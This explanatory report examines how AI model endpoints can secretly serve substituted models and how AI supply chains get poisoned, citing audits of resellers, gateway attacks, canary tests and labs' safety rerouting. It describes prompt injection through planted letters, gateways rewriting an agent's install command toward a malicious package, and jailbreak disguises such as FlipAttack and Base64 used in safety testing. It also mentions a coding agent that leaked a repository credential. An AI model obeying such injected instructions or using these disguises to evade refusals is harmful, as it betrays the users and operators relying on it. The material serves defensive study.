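# Model substitution and supply-chain poisoning behind valid credentials

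## What a valid credential proves about a model

Large language models are programs that generate text, and most organisations that use them rent access instead of running the models themselves. A customer sends a request over the internet to an endpoint, the network address where a provider answers requests for a named model, and pays for the reply. This exchange involves other software, including libraries that format requests, services that pass them along, and files that some developers publish and others download. All of it relies on credentials. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or origin, such as a secret key, a signature or a certificate. It is valid if it passes the system's check, regardless of who is using it or what model or software is behind it.

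Two kinds of incident can occur while every credential stays valid. In *model substitution*, someone serves a different or altered model under the name of the model the customer requested. In *supply-chain poisoning*, someone inserts malicious code, data or weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) into a component that others install or load because they trust its source. Public cases of both have accumulated since 2024.

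### One request from end to end

Harrow Mutual, an invented insurer, runs an agent in its claims department. An agent is a program in which a language model reads material, chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out. Harrow's agent reads claims letters, drafts replies and can release payments of up to £500. Its developers chose an invented open-weight model, Corvid-70B. Anyone may download the model's parameters, and several companies host it for paying customers.

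The developers begin by installing a client library, the package that turns a line of their code into a formatted request. Their installer fetches it from a public registry and compares the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, with the one the registry lists. This comparison catches corrupted downloads but not malicious releases, because the registry computes the hash from whatever file somebody uploaded with a working publishing token, the secret that lets its holder release new versions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists compromised maintainer accounts and malicious updates to legitimate packages among the ways attackers can get into agent software. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes such an attack in March 2026, when two releases of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling models, carried a program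 that stole passwords and keys.

The agent also needs Corvid's tokenizer, a file that splits text into the units the model reads, to count those units before sending a long letter. The developers download the file from a model hub and record the hash of the version they tested. From then on, any changed file fails the check. But if an intruder altered the file before the developers recorded its hash, the altered version passes. The tokenizer's hash also can't verify the weights, which are on somebody else's machine and which Harrow never downloads.

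When a letter arrives, the agent sends its request to a gateway, a service that passes requests from many applications to several model providers. The agent verifies the gateway's TLS certificate (TLS is the encryption protocol behind the padlock in a web browser), which establishes that the connection ends at a server entitled to the gateway's domain name. The gateway verifies Harrow's API key, which establishes which account to bill. It then decrypts the request and opens a separate encrypted connection to a provider, using its own key. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the whole exchange is therefore readable text inside the gateway, and that an agent on the outside cannot tell the provider's exact reply from a substitute. The gateway could change "Corvid-70B" to the name of a model a tenth the size, add a line to the prompt or edit the answer, and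 both TLS connections would remain valid. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 such gateways, most of them free ones from public communities, and found that nine injected malicious code. They also note that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

At the provider, a server checks the gateway's key and reads the model name. Harrow has no check of its own at this step. The server may run Corvid-70B as published, run a quantized copy (one with parameters stored at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost), or send the request to a smaller model because the large one is busy. The reply has a field that reads "Corvid-70B", which the server can fill in the same way in all three cases.

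Suppose the reply proposes paying the claimant £400. The agent sends the instruction to Harrow's payment system with an agent identity token, a credential that identifies the agent and lists what it may do. The payment system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and allows a £400 payment, but it does not check which model proposed the payment.

### Parties, files and computations

Harrow's checks test who is at the other end and whether a file has changed. A digital signature combines the two checks. The signer computes a digest *d* = *H*(*m*) of a message or file *m* and uses a private key to produce a signature on *d*. Anyone with the matching public key can then test the signature. If the test succeeds, a holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A plain integrity check only recomputes *H*(*m*) and compares the result with a value on record.

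Harrow, however, wants to know whether the reply *Y* came from running *M*, the model Harrow named, on *R*, the request that reached the model. The claim is that *Y* = *M*(*R*) or, more strictly, since these models generate text partly at random, that *Y* is a sample from the replies *M* gives to *R*. A signature test has no term for *M*, so a provider can sign *Y* with a valid key whichever model produced it.

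*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the same claim statistically. Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability that the endpoint gives it. The provider is honest if *Q* = *P* for every prompt the customer might send. A credential check does not measure either probability, and estimating them from outside takes repeated queries and statistical tests.

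*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an honest gateway that sits between customer and provider and picks the model itself. The gateway must select a model eligible under its declared rules, pass on a permitted rewrite of the customer's request, and return that model's output on that request. The paper proposes that providers sign a serving certificate for each response, which would expose a gateway that edited the answer or credited it to a more expensive model. The certificate would not show that the gateway had chosen an eligible model or left the customer's instructions alone, so the proposal needs separate cryptographic proofs for those two conditions. It also assumes that providers are honest, because a provider that runs the wrong model could still sign a valid certificate naming the right one.

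Harrow lacks what *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, calls *model provenance integrity*, meaning that when a seller offers access to a named model, only that model should answer the customer's requests. Worse scores or slower replies show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but a fault or an odd setting could explain that. Zhang and colleagues speak of evidence for substitution only when the outputs match a specific other model. Even then, they treat the match as support rather than proof, because fingerprinting a model by its outputs is probabilistic.

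Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its content: the weights, the instructions the agent runs under, and the intent behind its next action. Yet they later write that an agent credential proves which model is running. The earlier claim is correct for credentials in ordinary use. The later one could hold only if the credential contained a hash of the weights and something compared that hash with the weights actually in memory. At least one proposal they survey puts such a hash in the agent's identity record, but the proof also requires the comparison.

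Eight kinds of credential recur in the incidents.

| Credential | What a passed check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender holds a secret that belongs to a certain account | Whether the sender is the account's owner; anything at all about the model that answers |
| TLS certificate | The connection ends at a server entitled to this domain name, and outsiders cannot read or alter the traffic on the way | What the server does after decryption, including where it forwards the request |
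| Model name or dated version label | The provider claims that this model answered | Whether the claim is true; numerical precision; the software around the weights |
| Publishing token | The uploader holds the secret for releasing this package | Whether the uploader is the maintainer; whether the release is harmless |
| File signature | A holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes | Whether a thief held the key; whether the file was already harmful; whether any server loads it |
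| Provenance attestation | A particular build process, code repository and workflow produced this file | Whether an attacker had got malicious code into that process |
| Hardware attestation | Genuine hardware loaded code with a particular hash into an isolated area of the processor | Whether that code is benign; whether the hash covers the weights; everything outside the isolated area |
| Agent identity token | The caller holds a token issued to a registered agent or program, with certain permissions | Which model drives the agent; whose instructions it is following |

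Hardware attestation comes closest to what Harrow wants because it covers running code, not merely a file or a company. But Xie and colleagues note that it "proves code identity, not benignity". The hash is useful only to someone who can trace it back to inspected source code. An attested gateway like theirs would deliver the provider's reply to Harrow intact, whichever model had written it.

### Where the two classes begin and end

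Cai and colleagues list several forms of substitution: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a model from another family, and a variant with further training. They rightly include unintentional cases, since a customer who relied on the named model has the same problem whether the provider swapped models to save money or because a server was overloaded. Whether substitution occurred depends on which model answered, not on whether anyone lied, which is usually harder to determine.

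In supply-chain poisoning, the victim's own machine installs the harmful package or loads the harmful weights. One event can involve both poisoning and model substitution. If a company hosting Corvid-70B unknowingly downloads poisoned weights, the company has suffered poisoning, and its customers have suffered substitution because they receive answers from an altered model under the old name.

Disclosed fallback is not substitution. If Corvid's host sends overflow traffic to a second model and each reply is labeled with the model that wrote it, Harrow can see when it didn't get its first choice. The case is harder when a provider's documentation mentions possible rerouting but every reply still carries the requested model's name. The customer knows a switch may happen but can't tell when one has. For anyone interpreting a particular answer, this is much closer to substitution than to disclosure.

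An ordinary version update isn't substitution either if the customer used a name that the provider can move to newer models, but putting new weights behind a fixed name would be. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents both kinds of name. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated release of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to one fixed release whose weights the company commits to not changing. OpenAI notes in one changelog entry that the underlying model "will be regularly updated".

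Even when a model's name is fixed, the infrastructure around its weights, including the request router and the safety classifiers, can change over time, according to Anthropic's documentation. So Harrow could pin a fixed release, receive the right weights and still find the agent behaving differently. Some providers give a partial signal of such changes. Microsoft, for example, tells developers to watch the response field system_fingerprint for changes in the backend. The provider also fills in that field, so it helps developers notice honest changes but not ones the provider wants to hide.

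A package with a lookalike name can have valid credentials, but they belong to the wrong package. An attacker publishes a package whose name is one letter away from a popular one, and a developer who mistypes the name installs it. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (2024) treats this separately from attacks that insert malicious code into a legitimate package, either by hiding it in a proposed change or by taking the package over from a previous maintainer. Reading the name carefully defeats a lookalike but doesn't protect against a malicious release of the real package. The distinction is somewhat less clear on model hubs. After a model called WizardLM was withdrawn, an attacker published a fake under the same name with malware inside, according to OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks. Reading the name would not have exposed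 the fake, but checking which account had published it might have.

Prompt injection leaves every component unchanged. An attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a letter to Harrow's claims department, and the model follows them. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the agent's credentials remain valid throughout and that its model's hash still matches. The attack is neither substitution, since the right model computed the answer, nor poisoning, since nobody tampered with a component.

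A gateway that edits a reply from the right model is harder to classify, because it changes the answer, not the model. In one attack that Liu and colleagues describe, the gateway alters an installation command so that the agent fetches a malicious package. Both of the gateway's connections would still pass every check.

### Misuse, theft and hijacking

A credential can stay valid through all this in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

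A credential's rightful holder can misuse it. Corvid's host uses its own certificate and servers to run a model a tenth the size of the one it bills for. Revoking the certificate would achieve nothing, because the host would be entitled to a new one. The customer needs either evidence about the computation or a contract and someone able to enforce it.

A thief can use a valid credential. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens, the units in which providers bill for text. To the server, a request made with a stolen key looks like any other request on the account. With a stolen publishing token, a thief can release software under the maintainer's name, as happened to LiteLLM. Revoking the credential stops the thief from using it once someone notices the theft, but does not remove copies of the software that people have already installed.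 Those copies may also collect credentials from each machine they reach, which can then be used for further thefts.

An attacker can also *hijack the trusted process that holds the credential* without possessing the credential. For example, a build server compiles a package and signs the result. If an attacker gets code into the build, the server signs the attacker's work with the real key and issues an accurate record of where the file came from. Prompt injection does the same to an agent, whose token still identifies it correctly while it follows the attacker's instructions. Replacing the key doesn't help until someone cleans up the process, because the compromised process will receive the new key.

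Provenance attestations help against a thief who uploads a file from a laptop, because the upload lacks a record from the expected build process. They offer no protection if an attacker hijacks the build itself, because the record of where the build took place is still accurate.

### Where the security taxonomies put these incidents

OWASP, the non-profit behind the list that mentions WizardLM, gives supply-chain poisoning a full entry. Its 2025 text covers compromised supplier accounts, tampered weights, and malicious packages and model add-ons, and states that "there are no strong provenance assurances in published models". The scenario closest to provider misconduct is one in which an operator changes its privacy terms to train on customers' data. None of the scenarios involves a provider secretly answering with another model.

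OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, released on 3 August 2026, moved supply chain from third place to fourth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry now includes "artifact-trust failure", while data and model poisoning keeps its own heading in fifth place. None of the ten headings names silent substitution. Artifact trust could perhaps be stretched to cover it, but the customer of an endpoint never holds the artifact. The ranking method may not help either. A community vote counts for three quarters of the weight, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases count for the rest. Those databases are unlikely to include a provider that runs a small model under a large one's name, because there is no software flaw to report.

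OWASP also maps its 2026 risks, including its supply-chain entry, to outside frameworks. These include MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. The mapping doesn't cover silent substitution, because OWASP has no heading for it. NIST has separately published a concept paper on identity for AI agents, which Otsuka and colleagues summarise under five topics: agent authentication, authorisation, non-repudiation (making sure that a party cannot later deny an action), prompt-injection controls and governance. These topics do not include identifying which model produced an answer.

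Promptfoo's *LLM supply chain*, a vendor's guide for users of its testing tool, comes closer to covering this class. It counts "silent API updates" as a supply-chain risk and warns that a provider may change a model without notice and weaken its safety training. But it still has no entry for a reseller that never served the named model.

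## Resellers and hosts that did not deliver what they advertised

Some customers can't buy access to a model directly from its developer. OpenAI does not sell API access in China, Russia or Iran, and even where a developer sells access, its prices or payment methods may exclude students and small laboratories. Resellers sell access to these customers. A researcher pays the reseller by Alipay or WeChat, replaces the official web address in a script with the reseller's, and keeps the official model name. The script then runs as before.

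Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre, call such a service a *shadow API* if it bypasses a developer's regional limits, sells access through its own credentials and does not document where requests go. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure, which distributes OpenAI's models openly, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses which host handles a request. The researchers' audit, released in March 2026 and later revised, tested whether shadow APIs serve the models they advertise.

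### Seventeen resellers in 187 papers

The auditors started with the 2,113 papers from ICLR 2024 and ACL 2024 that had public code. Ninety-two of those projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The auditors then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where model developers restrict access.

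Buyers could learn little about the sellers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. A laboratory at a well-known Chinese university ran one, and its catalogue marked the source of some models as unknown. Another service drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offerings as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded.

Zhang and colleagues bought access to the same eight models from three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025, they sent identical prompts to these endpoints and to the official APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. E has 54 suppliers, but the researchers bought only its endpoints labelled as official supply, so E's results show it at its best.

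### Wrong answers from the right model

The largest gap appeared on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal benchmark, its accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini hardly changed. At each reseller, it matched the official version on at least 92% of the medical questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong.

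All three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints passed the audit's fingerprint test, which infers a model's identity from its replies, despite a collapse that looks like substitution. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but switched off or cut its reasoning step to save money. That fits poorly with the paper's results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that had stopped reasoning should suffer most there, but a statistical test for equality found no difference between Google's outputs and any reseller's. This is not decisive, because the test misses some substitutions. The three MedQA scores also lie within a percentage point of each other, which could be explained by a common supplier or a shared quirk in how the resellers passed on the test's settings. The paper does not settle the cause.

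The auditors also sent harmful requests disguised in four ways and had another model score how harmful the replies were. With FlipAttack, which reverses the characters in the request, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. With a disguise that encodes the request in Base64, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through reseller A. The drop for Gemini is much larger than the rise for GPT-5-mini, whose score stayed close to zero. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, because a model that can't unscramble a request can't do much harm with it.

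### Which model answered

Zhang and colleagues used a method called LLMmap to identify the models. It sends each endpoint a fixed set of queries, compares the replies with those of 60 known models, and reports the nearest model and the distance to it. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) were nearest to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.50%) were nearest to the advertised model, but their distance from it was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

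| Reseller | Model on sale | Nearest match | Output price, relative to the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1.00 |
| A | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 1.00 |
| A | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 7.25 |
| A | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.62 |
| A | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.62 |
| E | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 0.71 |
| E | Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.73 |
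| H | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.09 |
| H | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1.09 |
| H | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 |
| H | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.80 |

Four of the eleven are consistent with a seller billing for a large model and running a small open-weight one. Three more suggest an older DeepSeek model or one without the reasoning step. In the remaining four, the nearest match is a newer or more expensive model than the customer ordered. This is still substitution, but a seller who pays list price for tokens gains nothing from it.

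Chance doesn't explain eleven mismatches. The auditors tested the method on six endpoints of their own running known models, and it flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. However, the test covered only three of the eight models, and a reseller that quietly adds instructions to every prompt might also shift the fingerprint.

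Two GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, but the evidence that they differed from the official GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B. LLMmap has to pick the nearest of its 60 models, however distant. Reseller E's "GPT-5" lay at a distance of 23.50 from GLM-4-9B, while the official GPT-5 lay at 13.14 from its own reference. The two endpoints also scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is unlikely for a model with nine billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues reply that a small model can keep up with a larger one on standard tests, and they show Qwen2.5-7B nearly equalling GPT-4o-mini on a set of graduate-level science questions. But in the same comparison Qwen scored 3.33% on the mathematics problems against GPT-4o-mini's 14.44%, so a small substitute should be easy to detect on mathematics. The equality test found that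 both endpoints' outputs differed from GPT-5's, so something other than the official GPT-5 configuration probably answered at least some requests, though GLM-4-9B probably did not answer the mathematics ones.

The paper uses the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose replies match another model, and it adds that the term does not establish what the operator intended. This caveat matters because a reseller with 54 suppliers may not know what it is selling. The auditors did not get the resellers' accounts, because they feared that contacting them would lead them to change the endpoints under test. By the time of the revision, four of the 17 services had closed. Elsewhere in the market, several sellers had put "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, but these are also the sellers' own claims.

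### How a reseller makes money

Reseller H charges 1.09 times the developer's price for most models and could earn its 9% markup by passing requests on honestly. Reseller E charges $7.14 for a million tokens of GPT-5 output, for which OpenAI charges $10. If E bought at list price, it would lose $2.86 on every million tokens, so it must either get its tokens for less or serve a different model.

E may have done both. Its GPT-5 failed the fingerprint test, but its GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-pro passed at almost the same discount. It could apparently get genuine tokens below list price, which either a bulk discount or fraud could explain. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers*, which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes how some sellers can offer leading models at a tenth of the official price. They open new accounts in bulk and use up the free credits. They run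 up bills on stolen cards, or pay in advance and then reverse the payment. Some send their customers' requests through another company's badly built support chatbot.

A seller with a stolen supply may deliver exactly the model it advertises, so a low price is weak evidence of substitution. Stolen supply would also explain the odd rows in the table. If a seller pays nothing for tokens, GPT-4o costs it no more than GPT-4o-mini, and it may send whichever it has. The audit did not trace the source of any seller's tokens, so this explanation is a guess.

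Resellers also route traffic through each other's services. For their gateway study, Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays on 20 domains as bait. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026), strangers soon built these relays into working resale routes, which carried about 2 billion tokens. The traffic included 440 coding sessions and exposed 99 credentials. Customers had chosen only the first service in the chain and could not see that their requests also passed through a stranger's decoy.

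An honest reseller has trouble competing in this market because buyers see only a model name and a price, and only the seller knows where the request goes. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, and sellers of the good product lose money at that price and leave. Paying more may not help, since the audit found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy. However, the audit covered only 24 endpoints from three sellers, which is too few to support its claim that this "directly refutes" the idea that more expensive services are more faithful.

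### A much lower count from an interested company

BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports far less substitution, but the company has a commercial interest in this market. Over two weeks in April 2026, 10 of 171 endpoints gave at least one sign of a swapped model. Only 2 of the 149 endpoints with enough data did so persistently.

It is tempting to set 5.8% beside 45.83% and conclude that one of them is wrong. But the share of endpoints a test flags depends on the test as well as on the endpoints. Let *π* be the true share of endpoints that substitute, *s* the share of substitutions a test catches, and *e* the share of honest endpoints it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then

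*f* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*e*.

Given LLMmap's error rates in the controlled trial (*s* = 0.95, *e* = 0.03), an *f* of 45.83% implies that about 47% of the CISPA endpoints were substituting models. If about 47% of BazaarLink's endpoints were also doing so, its tests would have detected only about one substitution in eight, even if they raised no false alarms.

BazaarLink ran 625 probes in all, fewer than four per endpoint on average, and combined several kinds of evidence before classifying anything, whereas a single wrong nearest match was enough to fail the CISPA fingerprint test. BazaarLink also warns that endpoints may treat test traffic differently from ordinary traffic.

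More likely, though, the two groups of endpoints differ. Zhang and colleagues chose three resellers for their popularity with researchers and took eight endpoints from each, so one bad supplier can count several times. BazaarLink sampled more widely, several months later, and keeps secret which endpoints it tested, so outsiders can't check how it chose them. Neither figure is an estimate of how common substitution is across the market.

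### Published results under the wrong name

If a score in a research paper came from a different model than the one named, a reader who repeats the experiment on the named model will get a different result and won't know why. In safety research, this error can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. Someone who had tested FlipAttack on Gemini-2.5-flash through one of these resellers, for example, would have understated the risk from Google's model.

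It is unknown how many published results are wrong in this way. The 187 papers have public code that calls a shadow API, so their results could be affected, but Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any of them, partly to keep the papers' authors anonymous. They tested three of the 17 services, and tests from late 2025 can't show which model answered a request the year before. As an illustration, they estimate that if 30% of the papers had to repeat their experiments, it would cost $115,000 to $140,000 in fees and working time, excluding any later work that built on those papers.

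The auditors have been sending the papers' authors what they call provenance alerts, not accusations, and some authors have acknowledged them. The auditors ask researchers to record the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version and the date of access, and to keep the raw replies so someone can examine them later.

Researchers who use OpenRouter, an openly documented marketplace, have a milder version of the problem. Unless a customer picks a host, OpenRouter may send successive requests for one open-weight model to different companies, which may run it differently. In *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew claimed that 31 of 32 influential AI safety codebases used OpenRouter unsafely. A commenter objected that the chatbot Claude had done the underlying review and that the review counted MathArena, a mathematics benchmark,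 as safety research. These objections make the figure of 31 too doubtful to rely on, but the commenter agreed with the advice to pick a host and withdrew the downvote after Matthew revised the post.

### Canary secrets in two million prompts

Hosts make promises about how they handle customers' text as well as about the model. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers restrict their requests to endpoints with *Zero Data Retention*, which means the host is not supposed to store prompts or replies. Until late 2026, customers had little evidence beyond the hosts' own assurances that hosts followed this rule.

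HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested such promises between July and November 2026. His team sent AI services nearly two million requests containing *canaries*, secrets that exist only to reveal who uses them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each request carried a one-time web link, a fake login and a real but empty key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in one request. If someone opened the link or tried the key, Moore knew which request had leaked and which route it had taken.

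Dragos published the results on 19 November. Intruders had copied requests from at least three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of calls. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that the intruders were copying text as it entered the host's systems. Resellers on an inference marketplace could also read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore traced leaks to particular resellers by sending the same request to the same model through several of them and watching which secrets somebody used.

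The privacy settings often failed too. From July to October, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links in more than half of the requests sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Moore later identified the laboratory to Reuters as MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. The links were opened only when a host forwarded requests to MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models themselves. Atlas Cloud, an American host that forwarded requests to MiniMax, had chosen MiniMax's Singapore data centres to keep its users' data out of China.

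MiniMax said that a security system had collected links from messages and opened some of them to check for threats, but that it had not kept full conversations. Storing links from messages marked for no retention is still retention. The scanning could explain automatic visits, but not how one planted link reached a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging platform, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* notes that MiniMax's statement did not address that incident.

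OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, until they pass validation. Accounts differ on who the three hosts were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, drawing on the news site BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's own statement. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed hosts, and treats the disclosures by Together AI, Phala and Novita as separate from the removals.

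ENTER.CO reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. At Phala, an attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model. Novita said a routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's official API between 28 May and 11 November.

A customer's credential checks would have passed throughout. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Dragos as saying that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The endpoint's privacy label recorded only the host's promise, and the host could send the text to a company that had made no promise to the customer.

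None of this evidence shows that a host swapped a model. A canary can reveal that someone has read a prompt, but not which model answered it. Novita's mistake comes closest, but the customers asked for a MiniMax model and probably got one, run by MiniMax instead of Novita. A fingerprint test might well have passed every reply. OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests to find out where hosts forward requests, but these will miss any recipient who stores the text and never uses the bait planted in it.

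## Laboratories that rerouted or altered requests as a safeguard

A reseller that swaps models usually does it for money. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop their own models, have also answered requests with something other than the model the customer selected, citing safety. Automated checks flagged requests that the company considered too risky for the selected model, and most of these went to an older or more cautious one. For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic instead let the selected model answer some flagged requests but secretly made it less capable.

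### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In September 2025, users complained that OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes changed models without telling them. They had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-5, but ChatGPT switched them to a model with tighter restrictions when a conversation turned to something emotionally difficult. Cdr.cz's *OpenAI čelí kritice*, a Czech news report, adds that users could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened. One user described the menu of models as theatre because a hidden router actually selected the model.

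Nick Turley replied for OpenAI on social media that the new routing was temporary, worked message by message, and mainly concerned "sensitive and emotional topics". He said it was meant to protect users, especially vulnerable ones. OpenAI wanted a more conservative model to answer people who seemed to be in crisis. In Cdr.cz's account of the reply, Turley did not name that model, say what share of messages it answered, or promise any change.

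Routing one message at a time keeps most of a conversation on the model the user picked. It also makes the switch harder to notice, since two replies from the stricter model may appear among twenty from GPT-4o. Tone alone was weak evidence of a switch, because GPT-4o's own replies vary. Turley's statement confirmed the complaints.

Some subscribers compared the routing to a television with parental controls locked on in a house without children. The comparison fits adults who were discussing an old grief or the plot of a novel. It fits less well for users in danger, whom OpenAI can identify only with software that makes mistakes. But OpenAI could still have told users about the switch. A message saying that a conversation looked like a crisis might upset the user, but a small label naming the model probably would not.

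### The Codex log

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a new model for Codex, its agent for writing software. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's launch document on the model's tests and risks, explains that the company was not certain the model deserved the label. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but OpenAI considers this necessary, not sufficient, for a High rating. It matched GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous coding model, on one test and beat it by only 90% to 87% on another. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

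OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex developers, describes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which looked for signs of suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 instead of the new model. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. At first, the checks applied to whole accounts, and developers whose accounts were flagged could regain access to the new model by verifying their identity. When the rerouting began, most users couldn't see it in the product because only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice when OpenAI had rerouted a request. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other programs within days.

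On 12 February, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning found that it had become much slower and that its answers felt different. Slowness alone proves little. Another user had found the new model about three times slower than the old one and suspected only heavy demand at launch, according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. But the subscriber also published part of a log in *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post.

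Codex runs on the user's computer and receives each reply from OpenAI's server as a stream of small messages. The last message marks the reply as complete and includes the name of the model that produced it. When detailed logging is on, Codex writes this message to a file. The subscriber had expected GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model name in the file was "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", a dated release of GPT-5.2.

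The model name in the reply is good evidence because OpenAI's own server filled it in, and OpenAI had no reason to credit a weaker model falsely. It also matches the policy OpenAI had published. But, as with any model name in a reply, its reliability depends on the company that filled it in.

The log can't show whether OpenAI was right to flag the account. OpenAI intended to move risky security work to GPT-5.2 and warned that its classifiers would sometimes catch legitimate work. Users on the forum complained that this had happened, and one accused OpenAI of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take the model away from people who already had it. The subscriber from Hacker News later reported that the rerouting had returned even after identity verification. If so, it was a fault by OpenAI's own standard, since verification was supposed to restore access. Neither complaint shows how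 many accounts OpenAI flagged wrongly. Because the checks covered accounts and not single requests, each mistake could also keep a developer from using the new model for unrelated work.

OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases and asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command. For companies that call the model from their own software, a flagged request would instead return an error with the code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI text that a user quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. The error could stop a customer's program, but the customer would not mistake it for an answer from GPT-5.3-Codex.

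### What happened to a flagged request in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. Two press accounts of those safeguards contradict each other, and both are wrong about what was hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted certain requests to a lesser model. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that hidden guardrails altered answers to suspected *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train another.

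At the launch, Anthropic announced visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request on one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user every time. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

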